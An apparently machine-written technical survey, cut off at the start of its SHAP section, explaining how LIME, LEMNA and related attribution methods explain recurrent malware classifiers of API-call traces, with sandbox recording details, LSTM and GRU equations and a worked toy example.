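# SHAP, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and attention as explanations for classifiers of API-call traces

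## API-call traces and the recurrent networks that classify them

To open a file, change a system setting or contact another machine, a computer program must send a request to the operating system or to a library that stands in between. Each such request is an API (application programming interface) call. Security companies run suspicious programs in isolation and record their calls in order. This record, called a trace, goes to a classifier, which returns a probability that the program is malicious. Many of these classifiers are recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a numerical memory from each item to the next. Even if such a network is accurate, a score of 0.97 does not show an analyst which of the hundreds or thousands of calls produced it.

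Researchers use four methods to fill that gap. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes calls at random and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the score among the calls by a rule from game theory. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back through the network, layer by layer, to the calls. Attention is part of the network itself and gives each position in the trace a weight, which researchers can read once the network has run. Experiments are needed to check whether a method picks out the calls the network relied on, and whether it would pick out the same calls again. Researchers have studied both questions far more on text than on malware.

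Running a program takes substantial resources, and static analysis, which inspects the file without running it, is much faster. But encrypting a program hides most of what static analysis can inspect. In *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset*, Bošanský, Kouba and colleagues (2022) compared classification with and without behavioural data on 48,976 malicious Windows programs from ten families, training on samples from before August 2019 and testing on later ones. A non-recurrent network that received static properties and a summary of behaviour identified the correct family for 94.5% of the test samples. With static properties alone, accuracy was about 63%. The static model had scored well above 95% when they mixed old and new samples at random, so much of that accuracy depended on features that were less useful for classifying later samples.

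Some detectors use the list of functions that a file imports instead of a trace, as *Delphi Scanner* (2026) does, because traces must be recorded in a controlled environment and depend on how realistic it is. Unlike a trace, an import list does not give the order of execution or show that the program ever called the functions.

### Recording a trace

The isolated environment is a sandbox. CAPE, an open-source sandbox descended from the older Cuckoo, starts a fresh virtual machine for every analysis and observes the program through API hooks. A hook is a detour written into a function's machine code. Cuckoo Monitor's *Components*, the documentation of Cuckoo's recording software, describes how a hook works. The monitor overwrites the first bytes of the function with a jump to its own code. When the program calls the function, this code checks a counter to find out whether another hook is already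 active in the same thread. If none is, a handler logs the call with its parameters, then runs the original function through a stub that holds the displaced bytes and returns the result to the program.

The monitor doesn't log a call made while another hook is active. For example, the C function `system()` calls `CreateProcessInternalW()` internally, and the monitor logs only `system()` because the second entry would be a duplicate. The monitor can also skip long sleeps, which otherwise tend to run the analysis into its time limit. A trace therefore leaves some things out, and what it leaves out depends on the recorder. *Dynamic Malware Analysis with Feature Engineering and Feature Learning* (Zhang, Qi and Wang, 2019) uses the 312 calls that Cuckoo tracks, in 17 categories. *Malware Classification with LSTM and GRU Language Models and a Character-Level CNN* (Athiwaratkun and Stokes, 2017)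 uses 114 high-level events from Microsoft's anti-malware engine, which maps the many ways of opening a file to one event. *Malware Detection based on API Calls* (Merilehto, 2026) uses traces that cover 59 functions of a single Windows library, ntdll.dll. A ranking of calls from one of these sets can't be compared directly with a ranking from another.

Time limits do more damage, because a short run may never meet the condition that triggers an important behaviour, as *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) points out. *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes runs of two minutes per sample. The losses can be large and vary by family. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) reports that 61 of 65 Vidar samples left a rich behavioural record in a CAPEv2 sandbox with Windows 10, compared with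 91 of 244 for AsyncRAT and none of 200 for Phorpiex. No explanation method can recover behaviour missing from the trace, so if the payload never ran, the method can at most rank the calls made before it.

### From trace to model input

Each entry in a sandbox report records a call's name and arguments. *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences* (Qu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example entry for `LdrGetProcedureAddress`, a call that looks up a function inside a loaded library. Its arguments include the library (ADVAPI32.dll), the requested function (CryptDeriveKey), an ordinal of 0 and two memory addresses.

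The simplest encoding drops the arguments. Every distinct call name becomes a token, meaning one entry in a fixed vocabulary, and receives an integer index. Athiwaratkun and Stokes, for example, number their events from 0 to 113. The integers have no useful order, so the model replaces each with a vector of learned numbers, its embedding. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, let $v_t$ be a vector of $V$ zeros except for a one at the index of the $t$-th call, and let $E$ be a $V \times d$ matrix of trainable weights. Then

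$$x_t = E^{\top} v_t,$$

which simply picks out the row of $E$ that belongs to that call. The network's input is the sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$, where $T$ is the length of the trace.

Dropping the arguments has a price. As Zhang and colleagues note, a write may be harmless when the program created the file itself and malicious when the target is a system file, and without the path the two calls are identical. They kept the arguments by hashing them. Each call became 102 numbers, of which 8 came from the words in its name, 4 from its category and 90 from its arguments. For a set of strings $s_1, s_2, \dots$ the value in bin $i$ is

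$$\phi_i = \sum_{j\,:\,h(s_j)=i} \xi(s_j),$$

where the hash function $h$ assigns each string to a bin and a second hash function $\xi$ gives it the value $+1$ or $-1$. Unrelated strings can share a bin. An explanation that points to one bin may therefore leave open which argument mattered, although adding up the 102 numbers still gives a value for the call as a whole. A different route treats the entire report as a text. In that version Qu and colleagues kept the 70,000 most frequent words as tokens, with one extra token to stand for every rarer word.

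Networks train on batches of equal-length traces, but raw traces vary widely in length. The logs that Zhang and colleagues collected ranged from a few kilobytes to a hundred gigabytes. Short traces are padded with a repeated special token, and long ones are cut off at a limit. Qu and colleagues tried limits from 256 to 2,048 calls and settled on 1,024, while Athiwaratkun and Stokes stopped at 200 events because longer sequences made their recurrent models worse. A call past the limit has no influence on the score, even if it is malicious. *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* instead splits the trace into windows of 140 calls and classifies each in turn, so an explanation covers one window rather than the whole program. Zhang and colleagues also removed consecutive repeats of the same call before passing traces to the network.

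The order of calls may help a classifier less than the use of sequence models suggests. In a 2026 reproduction of earlier work, Merilehto gave a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) only the number of times each of the 59 functions occurred. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and was calculated here for benign programs, was 0.21 on the first 50 calls, 0.76 on the first 100 and 0.87 on the first 2,500, with no gain beyond that. At 2,500 calls, counting pairs of consecutive calls scored slightly lower, though still 0.87 when rounded, and counting triples scored 0.71. These results do not show that order is useless, because about 97% of the samples were malware and the model was not recurrent. They do suggest that on some datasets a network could do well by little more than counting calls.

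### The LSTM and the GRU

A plain recurrent network computes a new hidden state, a vector $h_t$, from the current input and the previous hidden state: $h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$, where $W$ and $U$ are trainable matrices. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) explains that this network overwrites its state at every step, and that the training signal for distant inputs usually shrinks towards zero as it travels back through the steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) add gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old content the network keeps.

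Cahuantzi, Chen and Güttel (2021), in *A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences*, set out the standard LSTM, here in slightly different letters:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
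h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the $t$-th call and has $d$ entries. The hidden state $h_t$, memory cell $c_t$, input gate $i_t$, forget gate $f_t$, output gate $o_t$ and candidate content $g_t$ each have $m$ entries, and $h_t$ and $c_t$ are zero before the first call. The matrices $W$ ($m \times d$) and $U$ ($m \times m$) and the vectors $b$ are trainable, with a separate set for each subscript. The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

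The network retains information from earlier calls through the equation for $c_t$, which multiplies the old content by the forget gate and adds new content. If an entry of the forget gate stays at 0.99, 37% of what a call added to the corresponding entry of $c_t$ remains a hundred calls later; at 0.9, about 0.003% remains. Whether an early call still affects the final score therefore depends on gate values that the later calls help to set.

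The GRU has no separate memory cell and uses two gates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)\\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)\\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)\\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The update gate $z_t$ controls how much the new state takes from the old state and from the candidate state $\tilde{h}_t$, and the reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. The other symbols mean the same as in the LSTM.

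Published versions of the LSTM and GRU differ in their details, and a layer-wise relevance calculation written for one version would give wrong numbers on another. Chung and colleagues let the LSTM's gates depend on the memory cell as well, and they leave out the $b$ terms. The *GRU* implementation in PyTorch, a widely used software library, swaps the roles of $z_t$ and $1-z_t$ and applies the reset gate after the multiplication by $U_h$.

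Neither the LSTM nor the GRU is better on every task. Chung and colleagues found that both outperformed the plain recurrent network on speech signals, but neither was clearly better than the other. Cahuantzi and colleagues trained both to memorise artificial strings and found that GRUs did better on simple strings and LSTMs on complex ones. Malware classifiers often run two LSTMs over the trace, one in each direction, and join their hidden states. The state at position $t$ then carries information from the whole trace, not only the $t$-th call. This matters when someone interprets a weight on that state as a weight on that call.

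### From hidden states to a decision

The network has $T$ hidden states and needs one verdict. The oldest solution keeps only the last state, $h_T$, on the ground that it has had the chance to absorb everything before it. (If the trace ends in padding, the software must stop at the last real call, or $h_T$ will partly reflect the padding.)

The other common solution is attention, which averages all the states with weights that the network computes for each trace:

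$$
e_t = q^{\top}\tanh(W_a h_t + b_a), \qquad
\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\exp(e_j)}, \qquad
h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t .
$$

The vectors $q$ and $b_a$ and the matrix $W_a$ are trainable, $e_t$ is a raw score for position $t$, and the attention weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and sum to one. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) write this additive form with a further input, a query $Q$, such as the question in a question-answering task. A classifier of single traces has no such input, so the query term reduces to the constant $b_a$. Jain and Wallace also tested the scaled dot product, in which $e_t = h_t^{\top} Q/\sqrt{m}$.

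Athiwaratkun and Stokes compared attention with max pooling, which takes the largest value of each entry of the hidden state across the trace. Their best model overall was an LSTM with max pooling; attention came close but fell slightly behind at low false-alarm rates. The final classifier received the attention average together with the last hidden state and a record of which events had occurred. A call could therefore affect the classification through the last hidden state or the event record, and the attention weights would not reflect that influence.

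Call the chosen summary $h^*$. In binary detection, malicious against benign, one output is enough:

$$s = w^{\top} h^* + b, \qquad p = \sigma(s),$$

with a trainable vector $w$ and number $b$. A detector raises an alarm when the probability $p$ exceeds a threshold, and the threshold has to be strict because benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones. Bošanský and colleagues put the tolerable false-positive rate at about one in 10,000. Zhang and colleagues reported results at one in 1,000, where their model caught 71% of the malware in files collected the month after its training data, although its overall accuracy was 95%.

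A family classifier has $K$ outputs $s_1, \dots, s_K$, one per family, and a softmax turns them into probabilities: $p_k = \exp(s_k)/\sum_{j}\exp(s_j)$. The two tasks need different explanations. The Avast-CTU data contain no benign programs, so a model trained on them alone learns to distinguish Emotet from Qakbot but not to distinguish either from a benign program such as a text editor. A faithful explanation of such a model would give little credit to a call that every family makes, even if the call were malicious.

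A method can explain either $s$ or $p$, and the choice affects the contributions it reports. Raising $p$ from 0.98 to 0.99 increases $s$ by 0.70, whereas raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 increases $s$ by only 0.04. Two studies that report "contribution to the score" may therefore have measured different quantities.

### What an explanation is supposed to deliver

An attribution is a number for each call in a trace, meant to express how much that call contributed to the classifier's output. In most methods, a positive number means the call pushed the score towards "malicious", and a negative number means it pushed the score towards "benign". Attention weights cannot be negative, so they cannot show in which direction a call pushed the score.

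LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation are post hoc methods, which an analyst applies to a trained network without changing it. Attention is built into the network, and researchers dispute whether it counts as an explanation. *Neurlux* (2019), a detector that treats sandbox reports as text, displays attention over the registry keys that one correctly detected malware sample wrote. The words in those keys include "terminal" and "services". Terminal Services is a Windows name for its remote-access service, so an analyst could easily read remote control into those words.

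*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation that are often confused. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Suppose that all the malicious traces in a training set came from a sandbox with a slightly different start-up routine, and that the network learned to recognise this routine. An explanation that highlighted a registry write would then be wrong, even though it would seem more sensible than a correct one that highlighted a clock query in the first second. The start-up routine is an artefact, meaning a feature that separates the classes for reasons unrelated to malicious behaviour. Bošanský and colleagues warn of a blatant case in their own data, where some fields of the full reports contain detection results that reveal the label.

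Plausibility and faithfulness also require different tests. According to *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), user studies can assess plausibility, which depends on what the user knows and believes, but not faithfulness. Researchers test faithfulness with proxies because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

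Analysts need different explanations for different tasks. An analyst deciding whether an alarm is genuine needs a short list of calls to look up in the report, with arguments a person can read, and the list should stay the same from one day to the next. Neither readability nor stability is guaranteed. Qu and colleagues observe that models often rely on handles and memory addresses, which change from run to run and mean little to a human reader. An analyst deciding whether to trust the detector at all is looking for artefacts, so a surprising explanation is more useful than a reassuring one. Both analysts need explanations that are faithful to the model. The first also needs them to be plausible, up to a point, and is more likely to be misled by an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

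### A toy classifier

A very small example makes it possible to compare the methods by hand. Its trace has three calls:

- *a* = `NtDelayExecution`, which makes the program wait
- *b* = `RegSetValueExW`, which writes a value to the Windows registry
- *c* = `NtClose`, which releases a system resource after use

Waiting and writing to the registry are both common in harmless software. A program that does both might be waiting for the sandbox's time limit to pass and setting itself to run when the computer restarts, so the toy classifier, whose scores are invented, responds strongly to the pair.

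| Calls kept in the trace | Malware score |
|---|---|
| neither *a* nor *b* | 0.10 |
| *a* without *b* | 0.20 |
| *b* without *a* | 0.30 |
| both *a* and *b* | 0.90 |

Keeping or removing *c* never changes the score.

The most direct attribution is leave-one-out: remove a single call, run the classifier again and record the fall in the score. Jain and Wallace used this measure on words. For the toy trace it gives

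$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{without } a:&\quad 0.90 - 0.30 = 0.60\\
\text{without } b:&\quad 0.90 - 0.20 = 0.70\\
\text{without } c:&\quad 0.90 - 0.90 = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The zero for *c* is right. The other two values add up to 1.30, but the whole trace raises the score by only 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90. On its own, *a* adds 0.10 and *b* adds 0.20, and the remaining 0.50 appears only when both are present. Removing either call removes that 0.50, so leave-one-out counts it in full for both calls, which makes the total 0.50 too high.

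Adding each call separately to the empty trace has the opposite fault. It credits *a* with 0.10 and *b* with 0.20, leaving 0.50 unassigned. Leave-one-out can also assign too little credit. If either call alone were enough to bring the score to 0.90, removing one would not change the score, so both would get an attribution of zero even though the verdict depends entirely on them.

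## LIME: removing calls and fitting a simple model to the results

Leave-one-out overlooks calls that can substitute for each other because it never removes them together. LIME removes many random combinations of calls. This requires deciding how to represent a trace after calls are removed. SHAP requires the same decision, as do deletion tests, which remove the highest-ranked calls and measure how far the classifier's score falls.

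### What replaces a removed call

The most obvious way to remove a call is to delete it and close the gap. If the call was at position $k$, the network then processes call $k+1$ with state $h_{k-1}$ instead of $h_k$, so every later state can change too. The calls on either side of the gap become neighbours, and a network that responds to adjacent pairs may react to a pair the program never made. If the software deletes the call before it truncates the trace to the model's maximum length, a call from beyond the limit also enters the input, and the score reflects both the deletion and the added call.

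Replacing a removed call with the padding token keeps the other calls in their positions. Some networks skip padding, so the state passes unchanged from $k-1$ to $k+1$ and the result is the same as deleting the call. Others process the padding token like any other input, although the training traces contained it only in runs at one end.

A third rule sets the embedding $x_t$ to zero. This sounds like silence, but the LSTM still takes a step:

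$$c_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \odot \tanh(U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) + \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \odot c_{t-1}.$$

When an LSTM receives a zero input, its forget gate still erases old content, and its candidate term can still write new content. A GRU also updates its state. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, used zero embeddings to test explanations of an LSTM that detects vulnerabilities in source code.

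One study of a detector that reads Android bytecode replaced instructions with the no-op, an instruction that does nothing. API traces have no equivalent, so the closest substitute is a very common call such as `NtClose`. Because that call appears often in the training data, the altered trace is less unusual for the network. But the attribution then measures the difference in effect between the original call and its replacement. If `NtClose` itself pushes the score towards "benign", every call it replaces will look more suspicious than it should.

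Software written for text often replaces removed words with a placeholder. One example is ferret, a library for explaining language models. If an API-call classifier's vocabulary has an entry for unknown calls, the tokenizer maps the placeholder to that entry. If it has no such entry, some tokenizers silently drop the placeholder, so the call is deleted even though the analyst didn't choose deletion.

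None of these rules reruns the program. A program that writes to a file first opens it and receives a handle, a number that stands for the open file. Removing the opening call leaves a write through a handle the program never obtained. In a real run, the program would have received an error and perhaps done something else. ELI5's *black box text classifiers*, a tutorial for a Python explanation library, includes a prose passage altered in the same way, which begins "As my kidney , isn' any can". A network has not been trained on such input, so its scores there may be a poor guide to how it handles real traces.

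A dishonest developer can also exploit the difference between real and altered inputs. Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which the developer adds a check that recognises altered inputs and passes them to a harmless second model, so LIME explains that model instead of the one that classifies real inputs.

Removal also works better on malware than on benign programs. A few features can make a sample malicious, and removing them makes it look benign, but removing features from a benign sample seldom makes it look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues measured this on a non-recurrent classifier of static Android features. Only 31% of the benign samples had at least 5% of their altered copies receive the opposite verdict. If the score barely changes, LIME has almost nothing to fit, so its explanation is nearly empty.

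### The algorithm

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work with any classifier, so it needs nothing from the network except its scores. Applied to a trace, it has five steps:

1. Draw random masks. A mask $z'$ contains a 1 for each call to keep and a 0 for each call to remove.
2. Build the altered trace $z$ for each mask, by whichever removal rule applies, and record the classifier's score $f(z)$.
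3. Give each altered trace a weight $\pi_x(z)$, which is larger the closer the trace is to the original trace $x$.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ to the weighted scores, allowing it to use only a limited number of calls.
5. Read off its coefficients as the attributions.

In symbols, the explanation is

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g),
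\qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\rho^2}\right).$$

$G$ is the set of linear models $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z'_j$, $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text), and $\rho$ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ is zero if $g$ uses no more than a chosen number of calls and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select the calls with the lasso, a regression that drives small coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of the selected calls by least squares.

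In LIME's best-known text example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanations highlighted artefacts such as the word "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A malware analyst might hope LIME would similarly reveal that a classifier relies on traces of a sandbox's start-up routine.

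Ribeiro and colleagues also noted that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggested measuring how well $g$ fits the sampled scores and showing the user the result.

### The toy classifier

Three calls allow only eight masks, so there is no need to sample. Let each removed call halve the weight.

| Calls kept | Weight | Classifier's score | Linear model's value |
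|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 | 0.90 | 0.844 |
| *a*, *b* | 1/2 | 0.90 | 0.844 |
| *a*, *c* | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.311 |
| *b*, *c* | 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.411 |
| *a* | 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.311 |
| *b* | 1/4 | 0.30 | 0.411 |
| *c* | 1/4 | 0.10 | −0.122 |
| none | 1/8 | 0.10 | −0.122 |

Weighted least squares gives

$$g(z') = -0.122 + 0.433\,z'_a + 0.533\,z'_b + 0\,z'_c.$$

For the full trace this comes to 0.844, but the classifier's score is 0.90. The linear model can only add separate contributions, and 0.50 of the score appears only when *a* and *b* are both present. Masks that keep *b* have two thirds of the total weight, so the fit adds two thirds of the 0.50 to the 0.10 that *a* contributes alone, which gives *a* a coefficient of 0.433. By the same reasoning, *b* gets $0.20 + 0.333 = 0.533$. The two coefficients together include 0.667 for a joint effect of 0.50, so the fit lowers the constant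 by 0.222, from 0.10 to −0.122. This leaves a net 0.444 for the joint effect, which is 0.056 less than 0.50 and explains the gap between 0.844 and 0.90.

A user would have little warning of this, because the linear model accounts for 89% of the weighted variance in the scores, which looks like a good fit. The LIME package can print the linear model's prediction, which the user can easily compare with the classifier's score, but a small gap on the full trace doesn't guarantee small gaps elsewhere.

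LIME handles interchangeable calls better than leave-one-out. If either *a* or *b* alone brought the score to 0.90, LIME would give each of them 0.267 with the same weights as before, while leave-one-out would give each of them zero.

### Subtracting coefficients: the MalDetConv example

Maniriho, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2022) applied LIME to API-call sequences in *MalDetConv*. Their classifier passes the embedded calls through convolutional layers and then a bidirectional GRU. They trained and tested it on several datasets, including their own collection of 1,285 malicious and 1,285 benign Windows programs, which they ran in Cuckoo. On that collection it reached 96.1% accuracy with sequences of 100 calls. They chose LIME because it was open source, widely cited and highly rated on GitHub.

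For one malicious program, the calls with the largest coefficients towards "malicious" included `CreateToolhelp32Snapshot`, `Process32FirstW` and `Process32NextW`. A program uses these together to list the running processes, by taking a snapshot, reading its first entry and then moving on to the next. A mask that removes only `CreateToolhelp32Snapshot` leaves a trace in which the program reads from a snapshot it never took.

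The classifier gave one benign program a 0.99 probability of being benign. The largest coefficients for that program were 0.38 for `IsDebuggerPresent` and 0.26 for `FindResourceW`. Malware can use `IsDebuggerPresent` to detect that someone is analysing it, so a reader might have expected that call to count as suspicious. Maniriho and colleagues wrote that if both calls were removed, they would expect a probability of 0.99 − 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.37, but the correct result is 0.35.

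The slip is minor, but the method of calculation can give badly wrong results. A LIME coefficient is an average effect over many altered traces, most of which also lack other calls. Subtracting the coefficient is correct only if it equals the effect of removing one call from the complete trace. In the toy classifier, subtracting the coefficient of *a* from 0.90 predicts 0.467, but the actual score without *a* is 0.30. Subtracting both coefficients predicts −0.067, an impossible probability, when the actual score is 0.10. If either call alone were enough for a score of 0.90, subtraction would underestimate the score without *a* instead of overestimating it, predicting 0.633 when the score would still be 0.90.

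Subtracting the calls' coefficients from the predicted probability works if the calls contribute independently to that probability and the linear model fits closely at both the full trace and the trace without those calls. The coefficients alone do not show whether these conditions hold. Maniriho and colleagues expected a probability of 0.37 after removing the two calls, and could have tested this by running the classifier once more on the shortened trace.

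### The choices a user makes

Ribeiro and colleagues reported that 5,000 altered copies were enough to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Two Python implementations, ELI5 and DIANNA's *lime_text*, still use 5,000 by default, while Interpreto uses 100. These numbers suit short texts. For a trace cut at 1,024 calls, a model with one coefficient per position has 1,025 unknowns including the constant, so 5,000 samples provide fewer than five for each. Warnecke and colleagues used 500 samples even for Android programs with up to about half a million instructions. With far more unknowns than equations, the penalty on the coefficients determines most of their values.

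Kernel width is harder to choose, because no principle determines how wide the neighbourhood of a trace should be. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the default text version draws its masks. It randomly picks how many distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks which ones. On average it removes about half. At the default kernel width, a text that has lost half its distinct words still has a weight of 0.50, and the weight falls to 0.02 only when about 90% are gone. LIME's "local" neighbourhood therefore includes traces that have lost much of their content. Interpreto removes each unit with a probability of 0.5 by default, so nearly all altered copies of a 1,000-call trace would lack between 450 and 550 calls, and none would be close to the original.

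The toy classifier shows how much the kernel width can matter. With equal weights for all eight masks, the coefficients of *a* and *b* are 0.35 and 0.45. If each removal halves a mask's weight, they are 0.433 and 0.533, and if each removal divides it by four, they are 0.50 and 0.60. As the kernel narrows further, they approach the leave-one-out values, 0.60 and 0.70. On real text, the width can even change a coefficient's sign. Mardaoui and Garreau found a word whose coefficient was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2; the default is 0.25. SHAP replaces LIME's kernel with weights derived from game theory.

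The user also has to decide what counts as one feature. LIME can treat each position in the trace separately, or it can treat each type of call as a single feature and remove all its occurrences together. ELI5 ignores position by default, whereas DIANNA treats each position separately by switching off the bag-of-words option.

Suppose a program calls `NtDelayExecution` 300 times. With one feature per type, the call gets a single coefficient. It may be large, but an analyst cannot tell whether all 300 delays mattered or only the one just before a registry write. With one feature per position, removing one delay while many others remain may change almost nothing, so all 300 coefficients may be close to zero even though the network relies on the delays. Using types as features leaves far fewer coefficients to fit, since Cuckoo tracks only 312 different calls. It suits a network that does little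 more than count calls, but works poorly for one that relies on their order.

LIME can also remove larger units. Interpreto, for example, can remove whole sentences from a text. A comparable unit in a trace would be all the calls that use one handle, from opening the file to closing it. Removing these calls together would produce fewer impossible traces, but it would not show which of the calls mattered.

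Finally, the user chooses which output to explain. Maniriho and colleagues explained the probability $p$, while Interpreto explains the raw score $s$ by default. Coefficients for $s$ are on the score's scale, so subtracting them from a probability is not meaningful.

### What the coefficients converge to

Random masks make LIME's output vary from run to run. Researchers have analysed mathematically what the coefficients would be with unlimited samples, and whether those values make sense. For LIME on tables of numbers, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that if the model being explained is linear, the coefficients are proportional to its gradient, as they should be. They also showed that poor settings can make LIME miss important features.

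Mardaoui and Garreau extended the analysis to text, for models that receive weighted word counts. They proved that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows. Their proof requires a number of samples that grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. This would be impractical for a trace, but it is a worst-case bound. In their experiments on reviews with about 30 distinct words, the coefficients from 5,000 samples were close to the predicted values.

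One of their results bears directly on malicious behaviour that takes several steps. Consider a model that outputs 1 if $r$ particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. For a wide kernel and a text with many distinct words, their formula gives each of the required words a coefficient of about

$$\frac{6}{(r+1)(r+2)}$$

and gives all the other words coefficients near zero. A single required word gets 1, as it should. Two required words get 0.50 each, five get 0.14 each and ten get 0.045 each. LIME still ranks the right words at the top in theory, but the more words the pattern needs, the smaller their coefficients become. A detector that responds only to a combination of ten calls would give each of them a coefficient that sampling noise could easily hide, although removing any one of the ten would bring the score from 1 to 0.

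Word counts carry no information about order, so none of this analysis covers a recurrent network. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) comes somewhat closer, with a text classifier built on attention. With a single set of attention weights, and in a text without repeated words, LIME's coefficient for the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, w^{\top}\bigl(\alpha_t v_t - \tilde{\alpha}_t \tilde{v}_t\bigr),$$

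where $\alpha_t$ is the word's attention weight, $v_t$ the vector that the attention layer averages for that word, and $w$ the final layer's weights. The symbols with a tilde are the same quantities for the token that replaces the word. The formula makes the role of the removal rule explicit, because a different replacement changes the last term and therefore the coefficient. It also shows that LIME takes the final layer into account, which an attention weight by itself doesn't. In a recurrent network the vector at position $t$ depends on the other calls as well, so the formula does not carry over to the LSTMs and GRUs that read traces.

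### LEMNA: a variant for sequences

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, objected to two of LIME's assumptions: that the classifier is roughly linear near the input, and that features contribute independently. Their alternative draws altered copies by removing random features, as LIME does, but fits a mixture of $R$ linear models instead of one:

$$g(z') = \sum_{k=1}^{R} \lambda_k\,(\beta_k^{\top} z' + \epsilon_k),
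\qquad \text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j=2}^{T} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S \;\text{ for every } k.$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the share of linear model $k$, $\beta_k$ holds its coefficients and $\epsilon_k$ is a noise term. The expectation-maximisation algorithm assigns the altered copies to the linear models, then refits each model to its copies, and repeats both steps until the result settles. The explanation consists of the coefficients of the linear model that best approximates the classifier around the original input.

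The constraint, known as the fused lasso, limits how much coefficients may differ between neighbouring positions. This makes the method favour runs of adjacent features, such as the phrase "not worth the price" rather than the word "not" alone. Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a recurrent network that finds where functions begin in machine code and on a non-recurrent detector of malicious PDF files, but not on API traces. In their tests, LEMNA fitted the classifiers' scores more closely than LIME did. Each explanation took about ten seconds, with 500 altered copies and six linear models.

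A mixture of linear models does not solve the problem of joint effects. In the toy classifier, a linear model can exactly match the scores for the full trace and for each trace with one call removed. Its coefficients are then 0.60, 0.70 and 0, the same as the leave-one-out values, which count the joint effect of 0.50 twice.

The fused lasso can also make the ranking depend on tiny differences between coefficients. Guo and colleagues set $S$ to 0.0001 for machine code. Since $S$ limits the sum of all the differences between neighbours, the largest and smallest coefficients in the whole sequence can differ by no more than 0.0001. In the toy trace, forcing all three coefficients to be equal would give 0.322 to each call, including `NtClose`, which has no effect. Warnecke and colleagues, who set $S$ to 0.001 for sequences, saw a similar effect in an Android malware sample. After they scaled the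 attributions to between −1 and 1, LEMNA gave 2,048 instructions a value above 0.2, while layer-wise relevance propagation gave only 14 instructions a value that high.

Grouping adjacent bytes is reasonable because they often belong to the same machine instruction. But adjacent calls in a trace may be largely unrelated, especially if the recorder interleaves calls from several threads, and a program may write through a handle hundreds of calls after obtaining it. For API traces, a constraint linking calls that use the same handle would be better justified than one linking neighbours.

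## SHAP: dividing the score among the calls

LIME's user chooses how much weight each altered trace gets, and the coefficients change with that choice even in the toy classifier. SHAP takes its weights from a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint venture among its members. Here the members are the calls in a trace, and the gain is the rise in the malware score.

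### The Shapley value

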